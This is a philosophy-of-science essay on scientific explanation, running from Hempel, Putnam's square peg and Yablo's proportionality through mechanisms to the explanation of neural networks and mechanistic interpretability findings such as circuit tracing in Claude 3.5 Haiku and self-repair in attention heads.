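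Hempel concluded that nobody can completely explain an event if that means explaining everything about it. A complete explanation of the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 would have to cover the temperature at every point in the lava, and even why a museum in Naples displays the remains of certain victims. We can explain only particular facts about the eruption, such as how long it lasted. Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues give similar advice in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* to researchers who use artificial neural networks as models of the brain. Before asking whether a model explains vision, researchers should say whether they mean colour vision, object recognition or something else, because a model may explain one but not another.

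### The square peg

Some philosophers think extra detail can make an explanation worse. In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg discusses an example Hilary Putnam used in 1973. A rigid square peg slightly less than 1 inch across will go through a square hole 1 inch wide but not through a round hole of the same width. Geometry explains this. The peg measures about 1.4 inches from corner to corner, so it can't fit inside a circle 1 inch across.

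In principle, a physicist could instead deduce what the peg does from a description of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam denied that this would explain the peg's behaviour, because it would hide the relevant features among a lot of irrelevant information. Lugg objects that we could equally say the deduction explains the behaviour, but not in a revealing way. In that case, Putnam's example shows what people find easy to follow, and a being with enough patience could understand the behaviour without the geometry.

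Even someone with the patience to follow the physicist's deduction has a reason to prefer the geometrical explanation, which is that it covers more cases. The deduction covers one peg, so we can't infer from it whether a steel peg would also get stuck, or the same wooden peg on a warmer day. The geometrical explanation covers every rigid square peg with sides longer than about 0.71 inches. It also shows that we would have to change the peg's thickness or its corners to get it through. A physicist who repeated the deduction for thousands of pegs and looked for a pattern would find the geometrical one.

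The particles still explain why wood is rigid, which the geometric explanation assumes, and how hard we have to push to get the peg through the square hole.

### How much detail a cause should have

In 1992 Stephen Yablo proposed a general condition of this kind, called proportionality, which requires a cause to be described in neither more nor less detail than the effect depends on. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet triangle. The proportional cause is that the triangle was red. "Scarlet" is too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson triangle, and "coloured" is too general, since it would not have pecked at a blue one.

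The right amount of detail again depends on the effect. If the pigeon pecks faster at brighter reds, the exact shade is relevant to how fast it pecks.

Woodward adapted proportionality to his account of causes as factors we can intervene on. Roughly, a description of the cause should include every difference that matters to the effect and leave out the rest. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that such conditions can recommend explanations so general that they are almost empty. Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles it. Then "it saw something red or felt a tickle" fits its pecking better than "it saw something red". "Something happened that makes it peck" fits best but explains nothing.

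Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, reformulates proportionality in response to his critics and adds the idea of conditional irrelevance. A detail may matter to an effect on its own but stop mattering once we hold some more general fact fixed. Changing the triangle from scarlet to turquoise would stop the pigeon pecking, so the exact shade is relevant. But as long as the triangle stays red, changing its shade makes no difference. Similarly, rearranging the peg's particles could turn it into a sphere or a puddle, but no rearrangement that keeps its shape and rigidity will get it through the round hole. *Autonomy generalised* develops this idea and allows irrelevance to be partial, so that some lower-level details still matter.

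This does not fully answer Franklin-Hall, because the shade is also irrelevant given that something happened that makes the pigeon peck. But it shows that we can leave out the shade without losing anything that affects whether the pigeon pecks.

It is harder to show that leaving out the shade makes the explanation better. *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter 2023) adopts a common measure, on which one generalization explains more than another if it answers a wider range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose we listed every shade and whether the pigeon pecks at it. By this measure, the list would explain at least as much as the rule that the pigeon pecks at red things, although the rule is much easier to use. So proportionality gives good reason to think extra detail is often unnecessary,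 but weaker reason to think it is harmful.

### Mechanisms and their details

Biologists usually explain by describing mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, mechanisms became a major subject in the philosophy of science around the turn of the century, mainly through case studies from twentieth-century biology. In the best-known definition, which Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver gave in 2000, a mechanism consists of entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce changes from a starting condition to a finishing condition.

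For example, when a nerve impulse reaches the end of a cell, channels in the cell's membrane open and calcium flows in. Small packets of a chemical transmitter then merge with the membrane, and the transmitter crosses to the next cell. The channels, calcium and packets are entities, while opening, flowing and merging are activities.

Some mechanisms fail more often than they succeed. At many of the brain's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, most impulses release no transmitter. When an impulse does release transmitter, the mechanism explains how this happened, even though it was unlikely. This supports Scriven against Hempel, unless we can find a hidden difference between the impulses that succeed and those that fail.

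Critics thought mechanists believed that adding detail always improves an explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies this view. He accepts that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy, and that scientists have good practical reasons for leaving details out. His critics want him to accept the stronger claim that leaving details out can make an explanation better in itself, not just easier to use.

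Craver and David Kaplan later clarified that, in their view, we always explain a contrast, such as why the cell released transmitter when it might not have. They hold that a complete explanation contains everything relevant to that contrast and nothing else, and that adding a detail improves an explanation if and only if the detail is relevant.

This is plausible, but it depends on what "relevant" means. The peg's particles are relevant to whether it goes through the hole, because a peg made of jelly would squeeze through. If this kind of relevance is enough, a description of the particles improves the geometrical explanation after all. Craver and Kaplan could avoid this result by borrowing Woodward's idea and counting a detail as relevant only if it still makes a difference given what the explanation already contains. Once we say that the peg is rigid, its particles would no longer count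 as relevant.

Arnon Levy and William Bechtel argue that biologists often explain by describing how parts are connected while ignoring what the parts are made of. In one common arrangement of genes, X switches on Y, and Z switches on only when X and Y are both active. A brief burst of X doesn't switch on Z, because Y takes time to build up. This is true whatever the molecules are, as long as Y builds up slowly enough. To explain why Z takes ten minutes to respond rather than twenty, we have to know how fast the cell makes Y. Craver and Kaplan can accept all this, since the chemistry is relevant to why Z takes ten minutes rather than twenty, but not to why Z stays off rather than switching on after a brief burst.

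Robert Batterman's examples from physics are harder for them. Below a certain critical temperature, a fluid can separate into liquid and vapour. As it warms towards that temperature, the difference in density between the two shrinks in proportion to a power of the number of degrees remaining. The power is about 0.33 for both carbon dioxide and xenon, although their molecules are very different, and some magnets lose their magnetization in the same way. Batterman argues that describing the molecules of each material, in however much detail, would not explain why such different materials behave alike. Physicists explain it using renormalization, a mathematical method which shows that most of the molecular details make no difference near the critical temperature.

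Craver and Kaplan could reply that renormalization only confirms which details are irrelevant. But Batterman asked why they are irrelevant, and renormalization explains this without describing the particular mechanism in either fluid. He seems to be right about this question, but we may still need to consider the molecules to answer a different one. For example, the critical temperature is about 31 °C for carbon dioxide and 17 °C for xenon, and to explain that difference physicists have to consider how strongly the molecules attract each other.

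### Whether the exact instance stays unexplained

Hempel gives us a reason to doubt that a general mechanism can fully explain a type of behaviour while only partly explaining each exact instance. He argued that explaining particular instances comes first, and that a theory explains eclipses in general only in the sense that it accounts for any given eclipse. If a mechanism does not explain any instance exactly, it seems to leave every instance unexplained, and then it's hard to see how it could explain the type.

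Hempel's distinction between an event and the facts about it answers most of this objection. Astronomers can explain several facts about the total solar eclipse of 20 July 1963, such as why it occurred, how long it lasted and why people in Alaska could see it, even if they cannot explain how it affected the temperature in every street in Maine. Similarly, the mechanism of thermal expansion can explain why a particular rod got longer. That the rod lengthened by exactly 1.3 millimetres is a different fact, which the mechanism does not explain on its own.

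It is less clear what it means to explain that second fact "partly". Hempel defined partial explanation using one of Sigmund Freud's slips of the pen. In September, Freud wrote "Thursday, October 20th" in his notes, which he explained by his wish that a patient due on 20 October would come sooner. Even if strong wishes always shape our slips, the wish implies only that Freud would make some slip that expressed it, not that he would write that particular date. On Hempel's definition, an explanation is partial if it shows only that the event belongs to a wider class than the one we wanted to explain. He thought that many explanations in psychoanalysis and history are of this kind, and that they are presented as explaining more than they do.

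The definition is also too broad, as Hempel realized. Suppose the copper rod got longer and also turned green. An explanation of why it got longer entails that it got longer or turned green. This places the rod in a wider class that includes everything that turned green, so the explanation formally counts as a partial explanation of the colour. Hempel did not try to say which partial explanations are worth having.

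A better test uses contrasts. We can say that a cause partly explains an exact outcome if it explains why that outcome occurred and not some particular alternative. The heating explains why the rod grew by 1.3 millimetres and not 0.5, but it does not explain why the rod turned green. The test also works when another cause is stronger. Suppose we heat the rod while squeezing it hard enough that the squeezing alone would shorten it by 1 millimetre, and the rod ends up 0.2 millimetres shorter. The heating still explains why it shrank by 0.2 millimetres and not by 1.

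On this test, the more contrasts a cause accounts for, the more of the outcome it explains. Colaço and colleagues also treat explanation as a matter of degree. In their example, a tendency to eat ultra-processed food partly explains why a person weighs what they do.

Hempel's objection still applies when nobody can identify the relevant difference. In the chaotic example, x was 0.003 rather than 0.75 at step 33 because it started at 0.7500000001 rather than 0.75. Someone who knows the rule but can measure x to only nine decimal places cannot discover this. They can explain why nearby starting values end up far apart and why about a fifth of all values are below 0.1, but not why the value at step 33 was one of them.

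## Neural networks: an exact description that explains little

Someone who knows the rule of a chaotic process may be unable to measure its starting value exactly. Researchers who study a neural network on their own computer don't have this problem, because they can read every number in the rule and the input. But they usually lack an explanation they can follow.

### What the weights fix

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through many simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results, and applies a fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The number it passes on is its activation. Training sets the weights, and the network's architecture determines which units feed into which. Here is a very small network:

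h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = 1.01h₁ + 0.98h₂

The input is x, the output is y, h₁ and h₂ are the activations of two units in between, and the weights are 1, −1, 1.01 and 0.98. An input of 5 gives activations of 5 and 0 and an output of 5.05. An input of −5 gives activations of 0 and 5 and an output of 4.90. The network very nearly computes the absolute value of x, which is the size of x regardless of sign.

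In a network with billions of weights, the weights and architecture fix the output in the same way, but computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In the arithmetic that most programs use, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two machines can therefore give slightly different outputs from the same weights.

The other reservation is that a language model's weights fix the probabilities for the next word or part of a word, but not which one is chosen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish the model, which outputs these probabilities, from the system built around it, which uses them to choose a word, often at random.

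In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman adds that a computer gives the same answers as the mathematical function only if the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly. This condition is a proviso in Hempel's sense, since a faulty chip would make a prediction from the function wrong without changing the function.

### An exact law for one network

Cartwright called combined laws, such as the one for bodies with both mass and charge, "super laws". These laws cover a case exactly but may explain little. The weights and architecture of every neural network define a function that is very like a super law.

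We can describe a neural network's computation exactly by writing out every multiplication and addition that leads from a given input to the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that this trace is a formal proof that the network gives that output. They don't consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating.

The trace nevertheless does well by Hempel and Oppenheim's standards, because the output can be deduced from true premises. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, conclude that networks are already explainable. Their example is a network that was trained on 41,479 images to sort mammograms into four categories of breast density, and that agreed with experts 90 per cent of the time in a clinic. To explain why it put an image in a certain category, Erasmus and colleagues would list the numbers that make up the image, every weight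 and connection, and the rule that the network chooses the most probable category. They also apply three other standard accounts of explanation, based on statistical laws, causal processes and mechanisms.

Erasmus and colleagues hold that an explanation is harder to understand when it is more complicated, but is still an explanation. In their view, people who ask for "explainable AI" already have explanations and want more understandable ones. Erasmus and colleagues use the word "interpretation" for the process of making an explanation more understandable.

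It is useful to separate explaining from understanding in this way, but the full list of weights has a problem besides its length, which is that some of it is irrelevant to any particular output. Erasmus and colleagues discuss a well-known example of irrelevance, in which a chemist explains why some salt dissolved by saying that someone had cast a spell on it, and that all salt under a spell dissolves. They say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in the way the spell is. But when our small network receives 5, its second unit has an activation of zero, so the output would be 5.05 even if the weight 0.98 were any other number. A trace of the mammogram network will likewise contain many multiplications by zero.

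In *Axe the X in XAI* (explainable AI), Páez denies that the list of weights contains any laws. Hempel held that a law must be general and can't just summarize a finite number of particular facts. Páez argues that a description of a trained network is such a summary. He also argues that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, since many different settings would produce equally accurate outputs.

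His point about verification applies only when we can test a network from outside but can't inspect its weights. His point about generality is better but incomplete. The equation for our small network covers infinitely many inputs, so it is more than a summary of particular cases. But it applies to only one network, as if Kepler's first law described only Mercury.

A trace is narrower still, because it covers a single input, like the deduction that follows every particle in one square peg. It doesn't explain why the network would put a slightly different mammogram in the same category. It also doesn't explain why the network does well on images it never received in training, which is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi most want to explain. With the weights, we can run the network on the second mammogram and see what happens. But as with a list of every shade at which the pigeon pecks, we can only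 settle such questions one at a time, and we would have to look for the pattern ourselves.

### Whether a simpler explanation must be wrong

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop relying on explanations of opaque models for important decisions and use simpler models instead. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote, in a passage that Páez quotes. If an explanation were completely faithful to the model's computation, it would be identical to the model, and we could use it in the model's place. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere.

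Rudin's argument works well against surrogate models, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one. For example, a short list of rules might reproduce 90 per cent of a network's decisions about loans and give wrong answers for the other 10 per cent. An applicant who receives the rules as an explanation can't tell which group she is in.

However, the argument holds for all explanations only if every explanation that leaves something out also contains a false claim. We can test this premise on our small network.

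| Statement about the network | Is it true? | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output is the absolute value of the input. | Only when the input is 0 | The errors of 1 and 2 per cent |
| The output is within 2 per cent of the absolute value of the input. | Yes | The exact output |
| When the input is positive, the output is 1.01 times the input. | Yes | What happens to negative inputs |
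| When the input is positive, the second unit has no effect. | Yes | How the first unit affects the output |

All four statements are incomplete, but only the first is false. The second becomes true once we state a tolerance, and the third once we state a range. Erasmus and colleagues call explanations of the third kind local because they cover only some of the cases a fuller explanation covers.

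An explanation can even leave out all the weights and still be exactly right. Buijsman discusses a theorem about fairness that Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2016. Suppose a network estimates each person's risk of carrying a disease, and 20 per cent of women and 10 per cent of men are carriers. We might want the estimates to be neither too high nor too low on average for either sex. We might also want healthy people to receive the same average estimate, a, whether they are women or men, and carriers to receive the same average estimate, b. The estimates then have to average 20 per cent for women and 10 per cent for men, which gives

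0.8a + 0.2b = 0.2

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.1.

The only solution is a = 0 and b = 1, so the network would have to identify every carrier with certainty and never make a mistake. This explains why a network that makes mistakes fails at least one of the three requirements, and the explanation is true of every such network, whatever its weights.

A loan applicant wants to know why the model turned her down, and, as Rudin could reply, a theorem won't explain that. This is a good reason to be suspicious of surrogates that people present as complete, but it does not show that every partial explanation is false.

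An explanation can also agree with a model on every output without being identical to the model. Suppose a network with a million weights computes absolute values exactly. "It computes the absolute value" is then right about every output but describes none of the weights. Rudin would presumably advise us to use the formula instead of the network, which is sensible if we only want the outputs. If we want to know how the network produces them, we still need to examine the network itself.

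### Useful and deceptive idealizations

Other philosophers accept that surrogates are false but still think they can be useful. In a 2022 paper, Will Fleisher treats them as idealized models like those in the sciences. In 2024, Emily Sullivan proposed a way to evaluate whether an explanation's distortions are part of a successful idealization or make the explanation deceptive. Páez similarly calls surrogates "true enough", a phrase he borrows from Catherine Elgin.

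In our small network, the same formula can be useful or misleading. Near an input of 5, y = 1.01x is exactly right, but someone who thought it described the whole network would expect an input of −5 to give −5.05, when it actually gives 4.90. Several popular methods fit a simple formula to a network's behaviour near one input, usually only approximately. Whether such a formula misleads people depends partly on whether they know how far from that input they can trust it.

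Páez proposes judging explanations by what people can do with them, because he thinks understanding something means being able to use what we know about it. Some of the experiments he cites had disappointing results. Van der Waa and colleagues (2021) gave people the rules behind a system's advice. This helped them identify the factor that had decided a case, but not predict the system's advice in new cases. Telling people only what would have changed the advice helped with neither task. In another study, showing people which parts of an image had most influenced a network's output helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

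Such experiments are good at showing whether an explanation helps the people who receive it, but less good at showing whether it is true. A false explanation can pass if it happens to be accurate on all the test cases, and people may do badly with a true one because they find it hard to follow.

### Calculations and causes

Páez also rejects causal explanations of networks. The "signals" that pass between units are numbers, so he thinks describing them as causes and effects is only an analogy. Real causal processes occur in the computer's circuits, but he sees no way to match them with the steps of the calculation. This seems too pessimistic, since engineers design circuits so that their physical states correspond to steps in a calculation.

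Buijsman agrees that a network is a mathematical object, but he thinks we can still explain its output by showing what the output depends on. If the input to our small network had been 6 instead of 5, the output would have been 6.06 instead of 5.05. Such claims are hard to make sense of in pure mathematics, where 2 + 2 could not have been anything but 4. For a network, we can usually check them by rerunning the program with a different input or a changed activation. Buijsman argues that such changes meet Woodward's conditions for interventions, apart from the requirement of causation itself.

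Without causes, however, it is harder to say why the input explains the output and not the other way round. We can also ask what the input would have had to be for the output to be 6.06, and some programs answer such questions by searching for the smallest change in input that gives a desired result. Buijsman answers that a network's instructions have a fixed order. Any machine that runs them has to start with the input, and overwriting the output at the end doesn't change the input.

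Buijsman acknowledges that this answer relies on causation in the machine, so his view differs little in practice from that of Erasmus and colleagues. To find out how much one unit contributes to an output, we can set its activation to zero and see what changes. The result is the same whether we call the explanation causal or mathematical.

### Matching outputs and matching steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two ways in which an explanation can be faithful to a network. It has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations at each layer, over some range of inputs. To see the difference, compare our small network with another one, which adds some constants as well as multiplying by weights:

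g₁ = max(0, x)

g₂ = max(0, x + 20)

y = 1.99g₁ − 0.98g₂ + 19.6.

For every input from −20 upwards, the two networks give the same output.

| Input | Output of both networks | Activations in the first | Activations in the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.05 | 5 and 0 | 5 and 25 |
| −5 | 4.90 | 0 and 5 | 0 and 15 |

Suppose we explain the outputs by saying that one unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative ones. This predicts the outputs of both networks equally well, but it is true only of the first, because in the second network g₂ is active for both positive and negative inputs.

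Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that if a network has learned to handle new cases, it contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can try to find. They call this the ur-explanation, an ideal account of the behaviour in terms of the structures the network learned. They allow that some networks may have only memorized answers or picked up unreliable shortcuts.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's main argument adapts a well-known defence of scientific theories, that the success of our best theories would be a miracle if they were far from the truth. They argue that networks also predict new cases successfully, so the networks' internal structures probably correspond at least roughly to something in the world. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of networks. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and the network responds to interventions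 as expected, it would be a miracle if the explanation had missed how the network works.

The argument is more convincing about explanations of networks than about the networks themselves, because researchers can inspect a network's activations directly. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, and this does not follow. We can describe the first small network in terms of the sum of its activations, s = h₁ + h₂, and their difference, d = h₁ − h₂. Its output is then

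y = 0.995s + 0.015d.

Here s is the absolute value of the input, and d is the input itself. The network now seems to take the size of a number, reduce it by half a per cent, and add a small correction that depends on the sign. This description is as accurate as the original about every activation and output. The original is more useful for working out which unit to remove to stop the network responding to negative numbers, and the new one for understanding why the network treats positive and negative numbers slightly differently.

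*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. In biology, one researcher may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a basic step, while another explains it by the channels in the cell's membrane. Neither level is more real than the other, and researchers choose between them according to what they want to know. Williams and colleagues conclude that we should judge a division by how well it helps us understand, predict and change what the network does, rather than by how well it matches the network's "real" structure.

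Someone who thinks only one division is correct could reply that the network replaces negative numbers with zero separately for h₁ and h₂, so these are the steps it really takes. This is a good reason to prefer the original description for many purposes, but it doesn't make the other one false. Even if several descriptions are correct, others are still wrong. For example, it is false that h₂ responds to positive inputs, however the network is divided up.

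Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on how much precision people need and what they want it for. They could therefore agree with Williams and colleagues about most actual explanations. The two groups still disagree about whether one ideal explanation underlies them all, but researchers can test an explanation against a network's activations without settling that.

### What a network can reveal about the world

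Scientists often explain a network to learn about the thing it predicts, such as a disease. A network is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the network. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that reliability and faithfulness are not enough to support conclusions about the thing predicted, because neither shows that the network works in the same way.

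One of their examples is a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays held back from training, but they relied partly on the markers that show left and right on the image. The X-rays of infected and uninfected people had come from different sources, and the markers helped the networks tell the sources apart. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

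More testing exposed this problem, but it wouldn't always. Oh and Jin suggest that the way staff position patients might be related to the diagnosis at every hospital where anyone tests the network. A network that relied on position would then pass every test. Even a network that predicts perfectly might have a different structure from the thing it predicts. Suppose our second small network were a natural process and the first were our model of it. All our predictions would be right for inputs of −20 or more. We could also describe every step in our model correctly and still be wrong about how the process works.

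Oh and Jin distinguish two conclusions that scientists might draw from a faithful explanation of a reliable network. The strong conclusion is that the explanation shows how the phenomenon actually works, which Oh and Jin reject unless scientists bring in outside evidence. The weak conclusion is that it suggests how the phenomenon might work, which gives scientists a hypothesis to investigate. Even the weak conclusion needs some support from existing theory, similar systems or possible experiments, because otherwise scientists can't tell a promising hypothesis from an accident of the training data.

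This is a strong reply to the claim that a network's success would be a miracle if it hadn't captured the structure of the world. A defender of that claim could say that success makes a shared structure probable, though not certain. But to know how probable, we would need to know how often successful networks share the structure of what they predict, and we can't learn that from one network and its explanation.

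The argument doesn't count against explanations of the networks themselves. The networks used the markers, even though the markers had nothing to do with the infection. DeGrave and colleagues confirmed that the networks used them by swapping the markers between X-rays of infected and uninfected people, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

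## Conditions and combined causes inside neural networks

Swapping the markers on chest X-rays showed that the networks responded to them, but did not show what happened between the image and the diagnosis. To study those steps, researchers change activations partway through the network's computation and see how the output changes.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published two papers on its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*. They train a second model to imitate parts of Haiku using "features", units that are each active on only a small share of texts. People can often label a feature by identifying what those texts have in common.

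*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Claude completes "36+59=", some features deal with the size of the sum and others with its last digit.

| Step | Size | Last digit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Look up a sum | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
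| State a result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

Neither path gives 95 by itself. But if the estimate of 92 is off by less than 5, the sum must be between 87 and 97, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

Both results are true of the actual sum, though less specific than the answer. "Near 92" is true within a tolerance, and "ends in 5" is true exactly. In Cartwright's carbon example, by contrast, one of the three energy levels does not occur in the actual atom.

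We can also describe what the paths do. For example, the last-digit features raise the score of every number ending in 5, including 85. This is a law of influence in Creary's sense, and it can be true even though Claude does not output 85. Researchers can also run the kind of experiment Cartwright wanted before accepting an influence as real.

Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activation of one group of features at a time, setting it to the negative of its usual value. Reversing the features for either number's last digit suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. Reversing the size features did the opposite. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", Claude answered 98, with the tens digit of the right answer and the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing "ends in 9" should then have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but Claude answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues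 warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers. The experiments are good evidence that the two paths are separate, but we cannot use the labels to predict exactly what happens when one path fails.

The same features work outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude predicts the year 1995, and the feature for adding 6 and 9 is active because 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. But the features for 4 + 5 raise the score of 9 only if nothing else intervenes. In "(4 + 5) * 3", other features respond to the multiplication, and Claude answers 27.

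When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as taught in school. This procedure gives the right sum but does not match the steps they found. They say their own method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and even then captures a small fraction of what happens inside the model.

### A shared running total

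Claude is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, known as the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, while MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) process each list separately. Each of these components reads the list and adds its own output to it, so the final list is a sum:

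r = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

Here each c is the output of one component, except that one c is the original representation of the token. The score of each possible next token is nearly a weighted sum of the numbers in r. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines a component's direct effect as what its output adds to the score of the correct next token. Direct effects add up much as forces do.

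Other steps break this additivity. Before computing the scores, the network divides r by a measure of its size, so what each component adds to a score depends on all the others. Attention heads compute how much to copy from each earlier token, and MLP layers apply thresholds or similar rules. The network then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, so raising one token's score lowers the other tokens' probabilities.

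A network actually needs such steps to add numbers. Suppose a unit receives a(x) from the first number and b(y) from the second, and is active when the total is positive. We want it to be active when the sum is 5, so it must respond to 1 + 4 and to 2 + 3. But

[a(1) + b(4)] + [a(2) + b(3)] = [a(1) + b(3)] + [a(2) + b(4)].

If both totals on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too, so the unit also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. No unit can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step from separate inputs. Ameisen and colleagues use this to explain why Claude has features for particular pairs of digits.

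To make contributions add exactly, Ameisen and colleagues fix how much attention heads copy from each token, and the numbers the network divides by, at their values for the prompt. The input to each feature is then the sum of the effects of earlier features and a few other terms. This is a definite comparative clause, and it excludes some real effects. For example, given the title "The National Digital Analytics Group" and an opening "N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG", but the word "National" hardly matters in the resulting graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which they had held fixed.

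### When later components compensate

The best-known claims about single attention heads come from sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights, three "name mover" heads do most of the final copying. But when researchers disabled them, later heads began to copy the name instead. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation when they disabled an entire attention layer.

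Rushing and Nanda measured this self-repair on ordinary text. They replaced one head's output with what it produces on an unrelated text, then compared the change in the correct token's score with the head's direct effect. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the score, but replacing its output lowers the score by only 0.2, and the difference of 0.3 is the self-repair.

Researchers tested every head in Pythia-1B, a research model with about a billion weights, on a million tokens, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete on average, but it varied greatly from token to token, and disabling a helpful head sometimes raised the score.

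Part of the compensation comes from dividing by the size of the running total. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the network divides by a smaller number and every other contribution grows. If s is the original score, d the change in the head's direct effect, and q the old divisor divided by the new one, then

change in score = (q − 1)s + qd.

If s is 15, d is −0.5 and the divisor shrinks by about 2 per cent, then q is 1.02 and the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The smaller divisor alone therefore makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that the division offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, measured where that effect is largest. Calling this offset "repair" is a little misleading, because it follows from the arithmetic and nothing in the network has to detect the damage.

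Other compensation comes from components that normally counteract the head. If a head raises a score by x and a later unit responds by lowering it by 0.7x, removing the head also removes the response, so the score falls by only 0.3x. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that two such heads account for 39 per cent of the self-repair after the three name movers are removed.

Removing a component therefore measures what the network would do without it, which may differ from what the component normally contributes. For the opposing unit, both figures are informative. The head adds x directly, and its total effect is 0.3x after the unit responds. The backup heads are a harder case because they were not copying the name in the normal run, so removing the name movers brings in a new cause. A small drop in the score then reflects what the backups can do and does not show that the name movers had done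 little.

Rushing and Nanda think that self-repair often does not matter to researchers who only want to know which components are important. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. But self-repair can be complete on a narrow set of prompts, and then removing an important head would make it look irrelevant.

### What "this head copies names" assumes

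As a universal claim about GPT-2 small, "this head copies names" is false. Used to explain why the model completes the sentence with "Mary", it seems to assume at least the following:

1. The text resembles the sentences that researchers tested, in which two names appear and one is repeated.
2. Earlier components have supplied the information that directs the head to "Mary" and away from "John".
3. Later components do not cancel what the head adds, and no backup has already done the job.

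The first two conditions concern what the head receives. If they fail, it may copy the wrong name or nothing. The third mostly concerns whether the copying affects the output. A head can copy "Mary" perfectly while an opposing head cancels the effect on the score, just as a magnet can pull on a steel ball without lifting it.

Backup heads fit the capacity reading well. They copy names in some ordinary text, though not normally in the test sentences. When Rushing and Nanda gave them the running total that the name movers usually read, they began to copy names in the test sentences too. So we can say that a backup head has the capacity to copy names, and the evidence for this isn't limited to its behaviour after the network is damaged. But the claim about capacity doesn't explain the output of the intact network, in which the name movers copy the names.

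### When the prompts change

Researchers also make claims about circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that supposedly carry out a task. They usually find a circuit by averaging over many prompts, and assume without checking that the network handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this assumption on three models. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks, found a circuit for each version, and checked whether it also worked on another version. A circuit passed if it reproduced the full model's behaviour on the other version about as well as that version's own circuit did.

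| Task | Works both ways | Works one way | Works neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completing "gave an apple to" | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which object is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **All pairs of versions** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

In one model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 on recalling the eighth, where a score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

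Rai and colleagues also mixed addition with the task about boxes and looked for a single circuit for the mixture. The one they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, although a circuit found on either task alone did badly on the other. Almost all the joint circuit's connections were also in one or both of the separate circuits. A circuit can therefore work well while combining two mechanisms, as "diabetes" once covered two diseases. We can't tell from a high score whether there is a single mechanism for a hedged law to describe.

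Wording alone can change the circuit for a task. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence patterns they used fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections. Since people can phrase a task in endless ways, Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for it.

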